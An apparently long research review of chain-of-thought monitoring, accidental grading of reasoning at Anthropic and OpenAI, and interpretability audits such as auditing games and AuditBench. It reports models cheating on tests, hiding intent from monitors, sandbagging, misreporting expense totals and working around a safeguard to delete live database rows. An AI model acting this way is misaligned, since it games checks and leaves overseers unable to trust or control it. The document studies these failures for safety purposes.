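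More information about the output doesn't guarantee more information about cheating. If *Y* is the property that a monitor looks for, then

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

The first term on the right is the information a monitor needs, and the second is information about the rest of the output. Reasoning that lists a program's variable names would increase the total, but it might not help a monitor see that the program was written to handle only the tests. Some mutual information is necessary for the reasoning to help a monitor, but it is not sufficient.

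The researchers added this bonus to runs that also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor. Without the bonus, the model cheated less on the coding tasks for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then went back to cheating while the monitor's accuracy fell. With the bonus, the model stopped cheating on the coding tasks during training and never started on the mathematics problems. On the Lean tasks, it cheated less but did not stop. For coding and mathematics, the monitor ended up about as accurate as in a comparison run that rewarded the model whenever the monitor's verdict matched the true label.

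GPT-5.4-mini then rated the finished models' reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely it explained the final answer.

| Training reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The same judge rated how easily a person could follow the text. Every model scored above 3.9, including those whose text the monitor could no longer read accurately, so clear reasoning can evidently have little to do with the answer. The coverage ratings also need caution, because adding the monitor to the reward on the mathematics problems raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 but made the monitor less accurate.

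The bonus turns a measure into a target, so the researchers checked whether a model would exploit it. They trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions and, in some runs, used the prompt to tell it either how the estimate worked or that the grader rewarded predictable answers. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of the runs with these prompts. But with one of the prompts, the share of reasoning texts that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, and the mutual information estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064. The researchers do not consider the change in the estimate meaningful, but it was slightly larger than the improvement the bonus had produced over ordinary training, from 0.039 to 0.051, so the bonus may partly reward repetition.

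Training with the bonus may also reduce performance. With the standard prompt, the model trained this way answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.4% for the model given ordinary training, but the gap nearly vanished with the other prompts.

A developer who trains on the estimate would also need another way to measure monitorability. When the reward included only the task and the monitor, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together on the coding tasks, with a correlation of 0.84. When the reward also included the estimate, the correlation was 0.19. This may be partly because both stayed high and varied less, but the weaker correlation still makes the estimate less useful as a warning.

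The method covers only properties that appear in the output, so it may not reveal, for example, whether a model recognised that it was being tested. Its main tests used models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Another version of *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* reports that applying the same reward in a separate stage after other training can restore monitorability. If that holds for larger models, developers could recover some of the monitorability they accidentally lost without retraining from scratch.

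### What separates harmful from harmless pressure

The clearest damage occurred when one part of the reward penalised a model for disclosing something that another part still rewarded. Baker and colleagues left the reward for cheating in place and penalised only the reasoning that revealed it, so the agent could keep the reward by changing the text. In OpenAI's main training run, engineers closed the loopholes instead, and the two tricks quickly became rare. Closing a loophole removes the benefit of cheating and therefore most of the reason to hide it. A grade that doesn't conflict with the task in this way should be safer. For example, DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in one language did not penalise the model for admitting anything, and consistent language might help a monitor.

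The need for written reasoning also offers some protection, because a model that can't solve a task without writing out its reasoning loses reward when it stops doing so. This protection is weakest for simple misconduct. In the outcome-property tests, Guan and colleagues found that the reasoning failed to reveal genuine misbehaviour only in tasks where tools or information were missing and the agent falsely claimed to have finished, a lie that takes no planning. A length penalty could weaken the protection for harder tasks too, because it rewards the model for writing less about any subject.

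The duration and breadth of grading also matter, though there is less evidence for this. Grading did no visible harm early in Baker and colleagues' experiment, and the narrow penalty on three topics affected one test, but researchers have not established how much grading a large model can undergo before its reasoning becomes less informative. Developers also cannot assume that ungraded reasoning is sound, because loopholes in the task reward alone degraded the reasoning of the small Qwen models.

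The practical response is to put as little pressure as possible on the model's reasoning and keep measuring how well it can be monitored. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong direct pressure on chain of thought, and that it will report monitorability results for new frontier reasoning models for as long as monitoring the reasoning remains important to its safety strategy. This policy takes care to follow because graders can be given the reasoning by accident, as happened in some of the training that Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines.

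## What did accidental grading of reasoning in released models show?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally graded reasoning while training models they later released. Both companies wanted to leave reasoning ungraded because it may then contain intentions that training teaches a model to leave out of its answers, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues. The accidents were not controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of how reliably developers avoid grading reasoning than of how grading affects it.

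### Anthropic's training error

Anthropic trains its models by reinforcement learning in many environments, each of which pairs a type of task with code that calculates the reward. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code in some environments access to the chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of training episodes (attempts at a task). The affected environments covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and, in a small set of environments, science, engineering and mathematics. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

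Showing a grader the reasoning doesn't necessarily change the reward. A program that only compares the final answer with a key gives the same score either way. But in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which learn to score text by how much people would like it, and anything in the reasoning could have affected their scores. So grading could have affected the reasoning in the 8% of episodes where it was exposed, but may have done so in far fewer.

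Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, and its test results are mixed. SHADE-Arena gives a model a secret side task and measures how often the model completes it undetected. When models wrote long chains of thought, earlier ones succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. Better control over what it writes could explain the increase. But Opus 4.6 had the same training error and still scored about zero, so the error alone can't explain it. Mythos Preview is also a much more capable model. In another test, where an investigator tries to extract a secret password over a long conversation, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6.

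Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase and found that the model solved mathematics problems just as well. This suggests that it wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. However, if the reasoning leaves out a motive, the paraphrase will leave it out too, so the test can't detect omissions.

Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning gives a complete account of how it thinks. Its narrower claim is that Mythos Preview probably isn't working through a topic in many steps if its written reasoning never mentions that topic, because the model does better on complex tasks when it writes out its reasoning. This limits how elaborate a hidden plan could be, but a model may not need a plan to deliberately do slightly worse on a task.

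### The same mistake more than once

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, criticised the company for two earlier incidents as well. Anthropic had exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to grading, apparently because it had no clear position on whether to avoid this. A separate technical error later affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of the run.

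Between those incidents, in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document describing the model's tests. The paragraph clarified that the company had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic has not listed Opus 4.5 among the models affected by the later error. But two separate faults caused the company to depart from this practice when it trained Opus 4.6.

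Webull, an investment platform, reports that Anthropic also found reasoning leaking into reward calculations for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in an estimated 2.7% of episodes. Anthropic called this a lower bound and introduced controls intended to bring the figure below 0.1%.

Companies that disclose such mistakes can look worse than companies that don't check for them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, thezvi (2026) reports having expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic disclosed, but not that it would disclose them all. Redwood Research thanked Anthropic for its openness and noted that the company's safety case didn't rely much on chain of thought. It also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of pressure from grading, citing how readily those models described their intent to misbehave.

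### What OpenAI found when it checked

Later in 2026, OpenAI reported that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system that automatically detects when training grades a model's reasoning, and used it to search past training runs. The search found that during part of the training of several recent models, language models acting as graders had seen the reasoning. For one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories. OpenAI shared a draft of its report with Redwood Research, which published a review of the evidence.

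OpenAI first compared the scores from a grader that saw the reasoning with those from one that didn't. Two graders that both lack the reasoning will sometimes disagree if their instructions differ slightly, so OpenAI measured that disagreement as a baseline. The graders agreed about as often in both comparisons, so access to the reasoning had no large effect on the reward.

OpenAI also looked for damage in the models themselves, using the monitorability score that Guan and colleagues had developed. The score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training, but the grading might have lowered it while other parts of training raised it. To separate the two effects, OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and found that the fault had not affected the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

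In separate experiments, OpenAI put different amounts of pressure on models' reasoning and measured whether the text changed, for example by sounding more confident. None of the amounts it tried changed the properties it measured. All but one of the experiments involved more graded samples than any of the affected released models had.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage was unlikely. Learning that OpenAI had trained on the reasoning would have made Redwood's reviewers more worried about releasing the models, but they judged that the evidence removed about 80% of that extra worry. Most of their remaining doubt was about damage too narrow for these tests to detect.

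### How a rare disclosure can disappear

Redwood imagined that GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scored. The grader gave those trajectories a worse reward and was otherwise uninfluenced by the reasoning. The penalised share of all trajectories would be

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. The review prints this product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. If the run contained ten million trajectories, a number chosen only for illustration, the grader would have scored 150,000 of them and penalised 150 for the remark.

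OpenAI's comparison of graders would probably miss this. Redwood thinks two graders without access to the reasoning might plausibly disagree 3% of the time. Adding the penalties for the remark would raise that to about 3.1%. With independent samples, distinguishing that difference from chance would take more than 200,000 comparisons of each kind.

The monitorability score could miss the effect of accidental grading even with unlimited data. A model might stop mentioning a goal of gaining power but still write openly about editing a test file. The monitor would then detect the editing as well as before, so the average score would stay level.

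The remark could still disappear, because in Redwood's example it lowers the reward and has no offsetting benefit. It is unknown whether 150 penalties would be enough to remove it.

Redwood's main argument that the accidental grading might have been enough to reduce monitorability is based on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood suspects that even a tiny fraction of the run could exceed the training in almost all published experiments on how quickly monitorability declines. The argument contains a multiplication error, so the affected fraction is ten times smaller than Redwood thought, but it could still be large in absolute terms. If the run covered ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), as Redwood guesses, the affected part would be 150 million tokens.

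The argument also assumes that a weak effect on the reward accumulates in proportion to training. Redwood expects this for simple reinforcement learning with small updates and knows of no strong evidence against it, but concedes that the teams training frontier models probably know much more. OpenAI's experiments are some evidence against rapid damage. However, training could remove general confidence and admissions of a hidden goal at different speeds, because general confidence appears throughout a model's reasoning and such admissions may be rare. Redwood asked for further experiments on rare admissions.

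OpenAI staff considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Staff, or models searching the trajectories for anomalies, may have read enough to notice if one in a thousand mentioned such a goal, but they would have been less likely to notice a vaguer remark. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that grading had suppressed this kind of disclosure.

If it had, a monitor would probably still catch the released model planning something harmful, because the model would still need to reason about the plan. Developers would mainly lose earlier evidence that the model had dangerous goals. Without that evidence, they might release the model, or train its successors on text it had written and pass on both the goals and the habit of not mentioning them.

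How reassuring the report is also depends on how much readers trust OpenAI. Redwood pointed out missing information in its first draft, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. Redwood found the result reasonable for readers who assume the unshared evidence supports OpenAI, but readers who suspect the company of choosing only favourable evidence would have no reason to be convinced.

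### Checking that graders can't see the reasoning

Both companies had a rule against grading reasoning, but they had to apply it in many separate pieces of software. Redwood stresses that it is speculating, but it suspects that several groups at Anthropic built training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that someone who read 100 random examples of the exact text sent to the reward code would probably have found the 8% error, if they knew to look for reasoning.

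The arithmetic supports that estimate but shows why the method fails for rarer faults. If a share *p* of episodes is exposed, the chance of finding at least one exposed episode in *n* random samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% (lower bound for Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | 94% | 110 |
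| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% (upper limit of Anthropic's new target) | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

For rare faults, a developer needs an automatic check. Redwood Research suggests taking random trajectories, changing only the reasoning and recalculating the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is affecting the score. This test can cover far more trajectories than a person could read, but a very weak influence could be hidden by the random variation. Searching the grader's input for the reasoning text would reveal the exposure even if the score never changed.

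Redwood guesses that it should have taken a few hours of work to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to set up a process that would catch most faulty environments before training. Redwood doesn't know Anthropic's systems, but even if the work took several times longer, it would be small compared with repeating a training run. A check after the first affected model could also have protected the next one. Redwood also recommends extra checks near the end of training, when a few samples may have more influence on the finished model.

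Training can still put pressure on a model's reasoning even when reward code can't read it. Anthropic starts training a new model on transcripts from earlier ones, and it selected some of those transcripts with filters that could read the reasoning. Those earlier models learned from still older ones, some of which had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Mythos Preview also sometimes writes text resembling its private reasoning in its answers, which training does grade. One Redwood Research author guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, and that the overlap between reasoning and answers matters more than the accidental grading. Redwood therefore warns company staff and outside campaigners against focusing too much on preventing direct grading.

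Later results from OpenAI are a reason to keep measuring monitorability as well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The overview doesn't link the decline to graded reasoning, and OpenAI was still investigating. A developer that had only checked its graders would have missed the decline.

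### Developers who grade reasoning on purpose

Some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, deliberately grade or filter reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for using one language during training. It also used one model to score the harmlessness of R1's reasoning and answer together, and another to score the helpfulness of the answer alone. Harmful-sounding reasoning could therefore lower R1's reward even if the answer was harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to avoid this kind of pressure.

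The Chinese company MiniMax went further with its M1 model by training its reasoning heavily against a learned reward model. The reward model favoured long texts, and M1 learned to exploit this by writing more. MiniMax had to watch for this throughout training and recalibrate the reward model. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, penalised length so strongly when training Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning is at most about a paragraph long, which leaves a monitor little to read.

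Developers can also shape reasoning through the training examples they choose before reinforcement learning starts. For Qwen3, Alibaba removed examples whose reasoning suggested guesswork, contradicted the final answer or was incomprehensible. Removing the contradictory and incomprehensible examples could make the model's reasoning more useful to a monitor. Removing the examples that suggested guesswork is riskier, because a model trained on the rest may still guess without saying so. DeepSeek filtered out mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code, which probably affects how readable the reasoning is more than how much the model discloses.

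These developers have a commercial reason to tidy up the reasoning, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it, not just a summary. They also vary in how much they disclose about training. Zhipu AI's description of GLM-4.5 doesn't make clear how much pressure training put on the reasoning, and Nvidia's account of Llama Nemotron doesn't make clear whether the reward model in the last training stage had access to the reasoning.

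Outside researchers can test the open-weight models for damage, and OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability tests to help other developers and researchers do so. But comparing R1 with Kimi K2, for example, would not isolate the effect of grading, because the models differ in size, training data and length of reasoning. A better experiment would train two copies of one open-weight model on the same tasks, with a grader that reads the reasoning of only one copy. Researchers could then count how often each copy discloses a fault they had planted in both.

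## What can an audit of a model's internals establish?

Training can stop a model from admitting an aim in its written reasoning without changing the aim. The model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, might still reveal that aim, because anything that influences the model's words has to pass through them. Interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent, and an interpretability-based audit uses it to look for faults that the model's answers, actions and written reasoning don't show. Such audits have found faults that researchers planted, but nobody knows how often they miss faults that arise by accident.

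### How an audit proceeds

Suppose an auditor hypothesizes that a coding agent special-cases the tests whenever a problem is too hard for it. The hypothesis may come from an odd run, a user's complaint or an unexpected pattern in the activations.

The auditor then reads the activations while the agent works. With labelled examples of special-casing and honest work, the auditor can train a probe. Without labels, one option is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each list of activations *h* as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary:

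*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each pattern *d* is a feature, and *f* is its strength. For any one word, nearly all the strengths are zero. A language model usually writes a label for each feature based on texts that activate it, so the label is a guess about what the feature means.

Other tools turn activations into words more directly. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which predicts the next word, to activations from a middle layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as whether the agent is thinking about hidden tests. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short description of the activations at each word without a question.

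A feature that is active during special-casing may cause it, or it may just reflect the test file that the agent has open. To tell these apart, the auditor intervenes on the activations. In steering, researchers calculate the difference *v* between the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, then add a multiple of it while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

If adding *v* makes special-casing more common and subtracting it makes it rarer, that direction probably affects the behaviour. But interventions can also create behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment.

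The last step is therefore to confirm the explanation in the model's ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve activations. Google's Gemma-3-27B claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returned values from 2 to 9, although the code returned 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named `max` and `min`, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`. This test, which anyone can repeat, showed that the names had misled the model.

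### Planted faults and blind auditors

Researchers can tell whether an audit works only if they already know what is wrong with the model. They therefore plant a fault in a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is. They call this exercise an auditing game.

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount.

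This shows that auditors can discover an aim that a model has learned to hide. It doesn't provide a general detection rate, because all four teams examined the same planted fault. The game also had no sound models designed to look suspicious, so it couldn't measure how often auditors would wrongly flag one.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. The auditors received five models, including two sandbaggers and three sound models with harmless odd habits.

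The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three sound models, so they classified one model in five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, so the activations contained useful evidence. But harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, also triggered the probes. The auditors had conflicting evidence and no reliable way to decide which readings to trust.

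In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know a model's true ability may not need that proof.

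Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may be harder to catch than ones that learn to sandbag by accident, because one team built them to defeat the other. They also had too few models to estimate error rates. Even so, the game shows that a correct reading of a model's internals can still fail to help an auditor decide whether the model is sandbagging.

### When a useful tool doesn't help the auditor

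AuditBench measures this problem on a larger scale. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 planted faults, such as constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or special-casing tests when a problem is impossible.

Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each. They planted the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The weaker method only gave the model evasive answers to imitate, while the stronger one also penalised confessions.

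The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of suspect model and tool.

| What the auditor had in addition to chat | Success rate, all models |
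|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format, from many varied openings | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message, in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the auditor chooses the first words of the model's response, in many variations | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, with the auditor writing each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
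| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in long conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools each use an additional language model to write varied inputs, and return all the results to the auditor. None of them reads activations. The same techniques gave no benefit when the auditor had to write the inputs itself, partly because it often didn't use the techniques. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never tried it.

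The tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference when the behaviour came from example conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool can reveal and how much it helps an auditor. In the models that special-cased tests, the SAE found a feature labelled as relating to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the auditor usually asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for special-casing.

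Misleading tools also waste an auditor's time. With Petri's transcripts, the auditor detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. It had spent much of its effort on Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation, and explored less on its own.

Some of this gap may be due to the auditor, Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of 2026. The researchers write that how a tool is set up for the agent may matter less as agents become more capable. But the benchmark also makes the auditor's task easier, because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty and every model has a planted fault. Deciding whether an unfamiliar model has any fault at all would be harder.

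### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether stronger agents could use interpretability tools to explain behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected responses from ordinary models, mostly to real users' prompts, and had an AI agent edit each prompt in several ways to see which edits changed the behaviour. The `randomNum` mistake came from this process.

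The researchers then turned the results into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To make the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. In some conditions, Opus could also send up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

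None of the three tools improved its predictions. The researchers found the same result with two main models under study and with predictors from three companies. They also had Claude Fable 5 adjust the instructions and settings for each tool overnight, without success.

The predictor used the tools' output, which sometimes helped, for instance by revealing an association the model had memorised. In other cases, the output left out the relevant information or pointed to the wrong explanation, and these cases cancelled out the gains.

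The tools usually described the concept in the edited text and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For example, descriptions of a range and of a wrong answer don't establish that the names `max` and `min` caused the answer. The NLA's descriptions explicitly included the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. For the rest, the predictor had to infer the cause from concepts that appeared close together, which is correlational evidence.

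One possible reason interpretability tools work on planted faults is that training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces of it in the activations even when the conversation is about something else. In one experiment, researchers recovered a secret word from a model by looking for active concepts that appeared nowhere in the prompt. With ordinary behaviour, the cause is often already in the prompt, so there may be no unrelated concept to find.

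The test excluded steering and other interventions because they come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. An audit that includes the third step might therefore do better. The test also covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal, and anyone with access to the model could find those by making the edit. Karvonen and colleagues see the failure as a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested without saying so, because no equally simple experiment can check the answers.

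### Internal evidence in Anthropic's system cards

Developers have used interpretability mainly for those harder questions. In its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic used it to look for unspoken awareness of being tested and unspoken reasoning about a grader. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic cautioned, for most of these examples, about how far to trust the tools. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic also compared the internals of different models and reported tests that suppressed a model's internal signs of recognising an evaluation.

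Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the process in more detail. Anthropic collected transcripts that its monitors had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. A Claude-based investigator then read NLA descriptions of the activations and looked for places where they conflicted with the model's stated reasoning or included something the model had not written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the result.

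In one case, a model auditing expenses noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its written reasoning, the model planned to include both and mention the overlap, but its final report gave the inflated total without mentioning it. At the point where the model made this plan, the NLA produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned a grader.

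A reader could see from the text alone that the report didn't match the plan. The NLA description suggested that the model was thinking about what a grader would notice, which might explain the mismatch. But Anthropic doesn't report suppressing this representation to check whether the model would then mention the overlap. NLA descriptions rarely stated causes in Karvonen and colleagues' test, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

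In another case, a safety rule blocked the model from deleting rows in a live database, and the model worked around the rule without asking the user. The NLA descriptions from just before it acted suggested that it believed the user had approved the deletion, but the user had not. If that reading is correct, the model acted on a false belief, and developers would need a different fix than for a model that knowingly disobeyed.

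Even an accurate description can be ambiguous. When the model wrote notes for its future sessions, the NLA described them as a "self-preservation" document, but the wording didn't express a wish to survive. Anthropic didn't consider this concerning in itself but thought it worth watching.

Readers can learn little from these findings about how common the problems are in the released model, because the findings come from suspicious transcripts of an earlier version. Anthropic presents the analysis as a check on the reliability of its alignment assessment, since behaviour tests could give misleading results for a model that hides its intentions. It doesn't present the analysis as sufficient grounds for release.

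In the same card, Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment as "very low". It cites monitoring during training and internal use, tests of the model's ability to act covertly, and the alignment assessment as a whole. The white-box analysis is part of that assessment, but Anthropic doesn't mention any white-box findings when explaining the rating.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. It claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Even if an inspection of the internals found no problems, it would contribute to only one of these four.

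Anthropic relies on activations more directly to prevent misuse. A probe screens all of Opus 5's traffic for signs of harmful hacking and sends suspicious conversations to a second classifier, which helps decide whether to block them. For this task, Anthropic has examples of forbidden conversations for training and testing, but it has no comparable examples of naturally occurring hidden aims.

### What a clean audit is worth

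If an audit finds nothing, how likely is it that the model has no hidden fault? The answer depends on three numbers: the share of models *p* that have a fault before the audit, the share of faulty models *d* that the audit detects, and the share of sound models *f* that it wrongly flags. The probability that a model with a clean result still has a fault is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

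Suppose 10% of models have a hidden fault and the audit never flags a sound one. AuditBench's success rates can serve as illustrative values of *d*.

| Assumed detection rate | Source of the rate | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No audit | 10% |
| 22.2% | Average across tools on the hardest models | 8.0% |
| 58.0% | Best tool, all models | 4.5% |
| 86.6% | Best tool on models trained with documents and the weaker method against confession | 1.5% |

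The difference between the last row and the second comes mostly from how researchers planted the fault and trained the model to hide it. Someone auditing a new commercial model doesn't know which row applies, if any. A fault that emerged gradually from ordinary training may leave weaker traces than one from a short course of special training. But a real fault could be easier to find if the model hasn't been trained to conceal it.

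False alarms make a clean result weaker evidence that a model is sound. If an audit flags sound models as often as faulty ones, a clean result leaves the chance of a fault at 10%. Neither AuditBench nor the game by Marks and colleagues measured how often sound models are flagged. In the one game that included sound models designed to confuse the auditors, the auditors flagged all three.

Better tools could reduce these errors, but there may be a theoretical limit as well. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, considers a case in which two different mechanisms produce the same reassuring signal. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates it with a test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, the program picks a random smaller number *a* and checks whether

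*a*ⁿ mod *n* = *a*

where "mod" gives the remainder after division by *n*. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some choice of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

An auditor could understand every line of an `is_prime` function that uses this test and be unable to tell from its calculations whether 561 is prime. 561 passes the test for a different reason than a prime does, but the function doesn't compute that reason. Similarly, a model might predict that its sensors will show a good outcome both when the outcome is good and when someone has tampered with the sensors, without representing the difference anywhere. Interpretability could not then recover the difference.

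This is a worst case, and ARC acknowledges that it may interest only theorists. Mathematicians have found better tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers, and ARC knows of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart. But its researcher put only about a 20% chance on a general theorem that would rule out the problem for sensor tampering.

### Does persuasive evidence have to be behavioural?

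Auditors who find evidence of misalignment still have to convince other people. Suppose a deception probe gives unusually high readings whenever a model has an apparent chance to escape, but the model never does anything wrong. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that these readings alone would be unlikely to persuade a company to take a costly step such as withdrawing the model, because people who don't know the method can't judge the readings for themselves. Redwood expects this to be true even if the method has very strong scientific support, so the evidence probably has to include behaviour that many people can understand.

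Anthropic's risk ratings in 2026 fit this prediction. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported interpretability evidence that the model knew some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. The misalignment rating was "very low" then and in July. Anthropic raised it to "low" in its August risk report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. The incidents may have been stronger evidence, so the sequence doesn't prove that internal evidence can't persuade anyone.

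The main reply is that evidence from internals can guide the search for behaviour. Redwood Research accepts this, and AuditBench contains an example. Some of its models criticised AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor found this bias in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. When it could also see SAE features, several of which concerned AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. The final evidence was the model's answers, which anyone could read.

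Activation oracles raised the figure to 14 of 16, but two of the tools that only generate varied inputs reached 15. Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from only a description of the behaviour. An internal clue is therefore most useful when easier methods wouldn't have suggested the same thing.

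Auditors who use internals to find bad behaviour also have to limit how hard they search. Redwood warns that with enough optimization it may be possible to make any model look misaligned. An input that causes harm only after thousands of automated adjustments is weak evidence of how the model will behave for its users. The auditor should report how much searching was done and whether ordinary variations of the input have the same effect.

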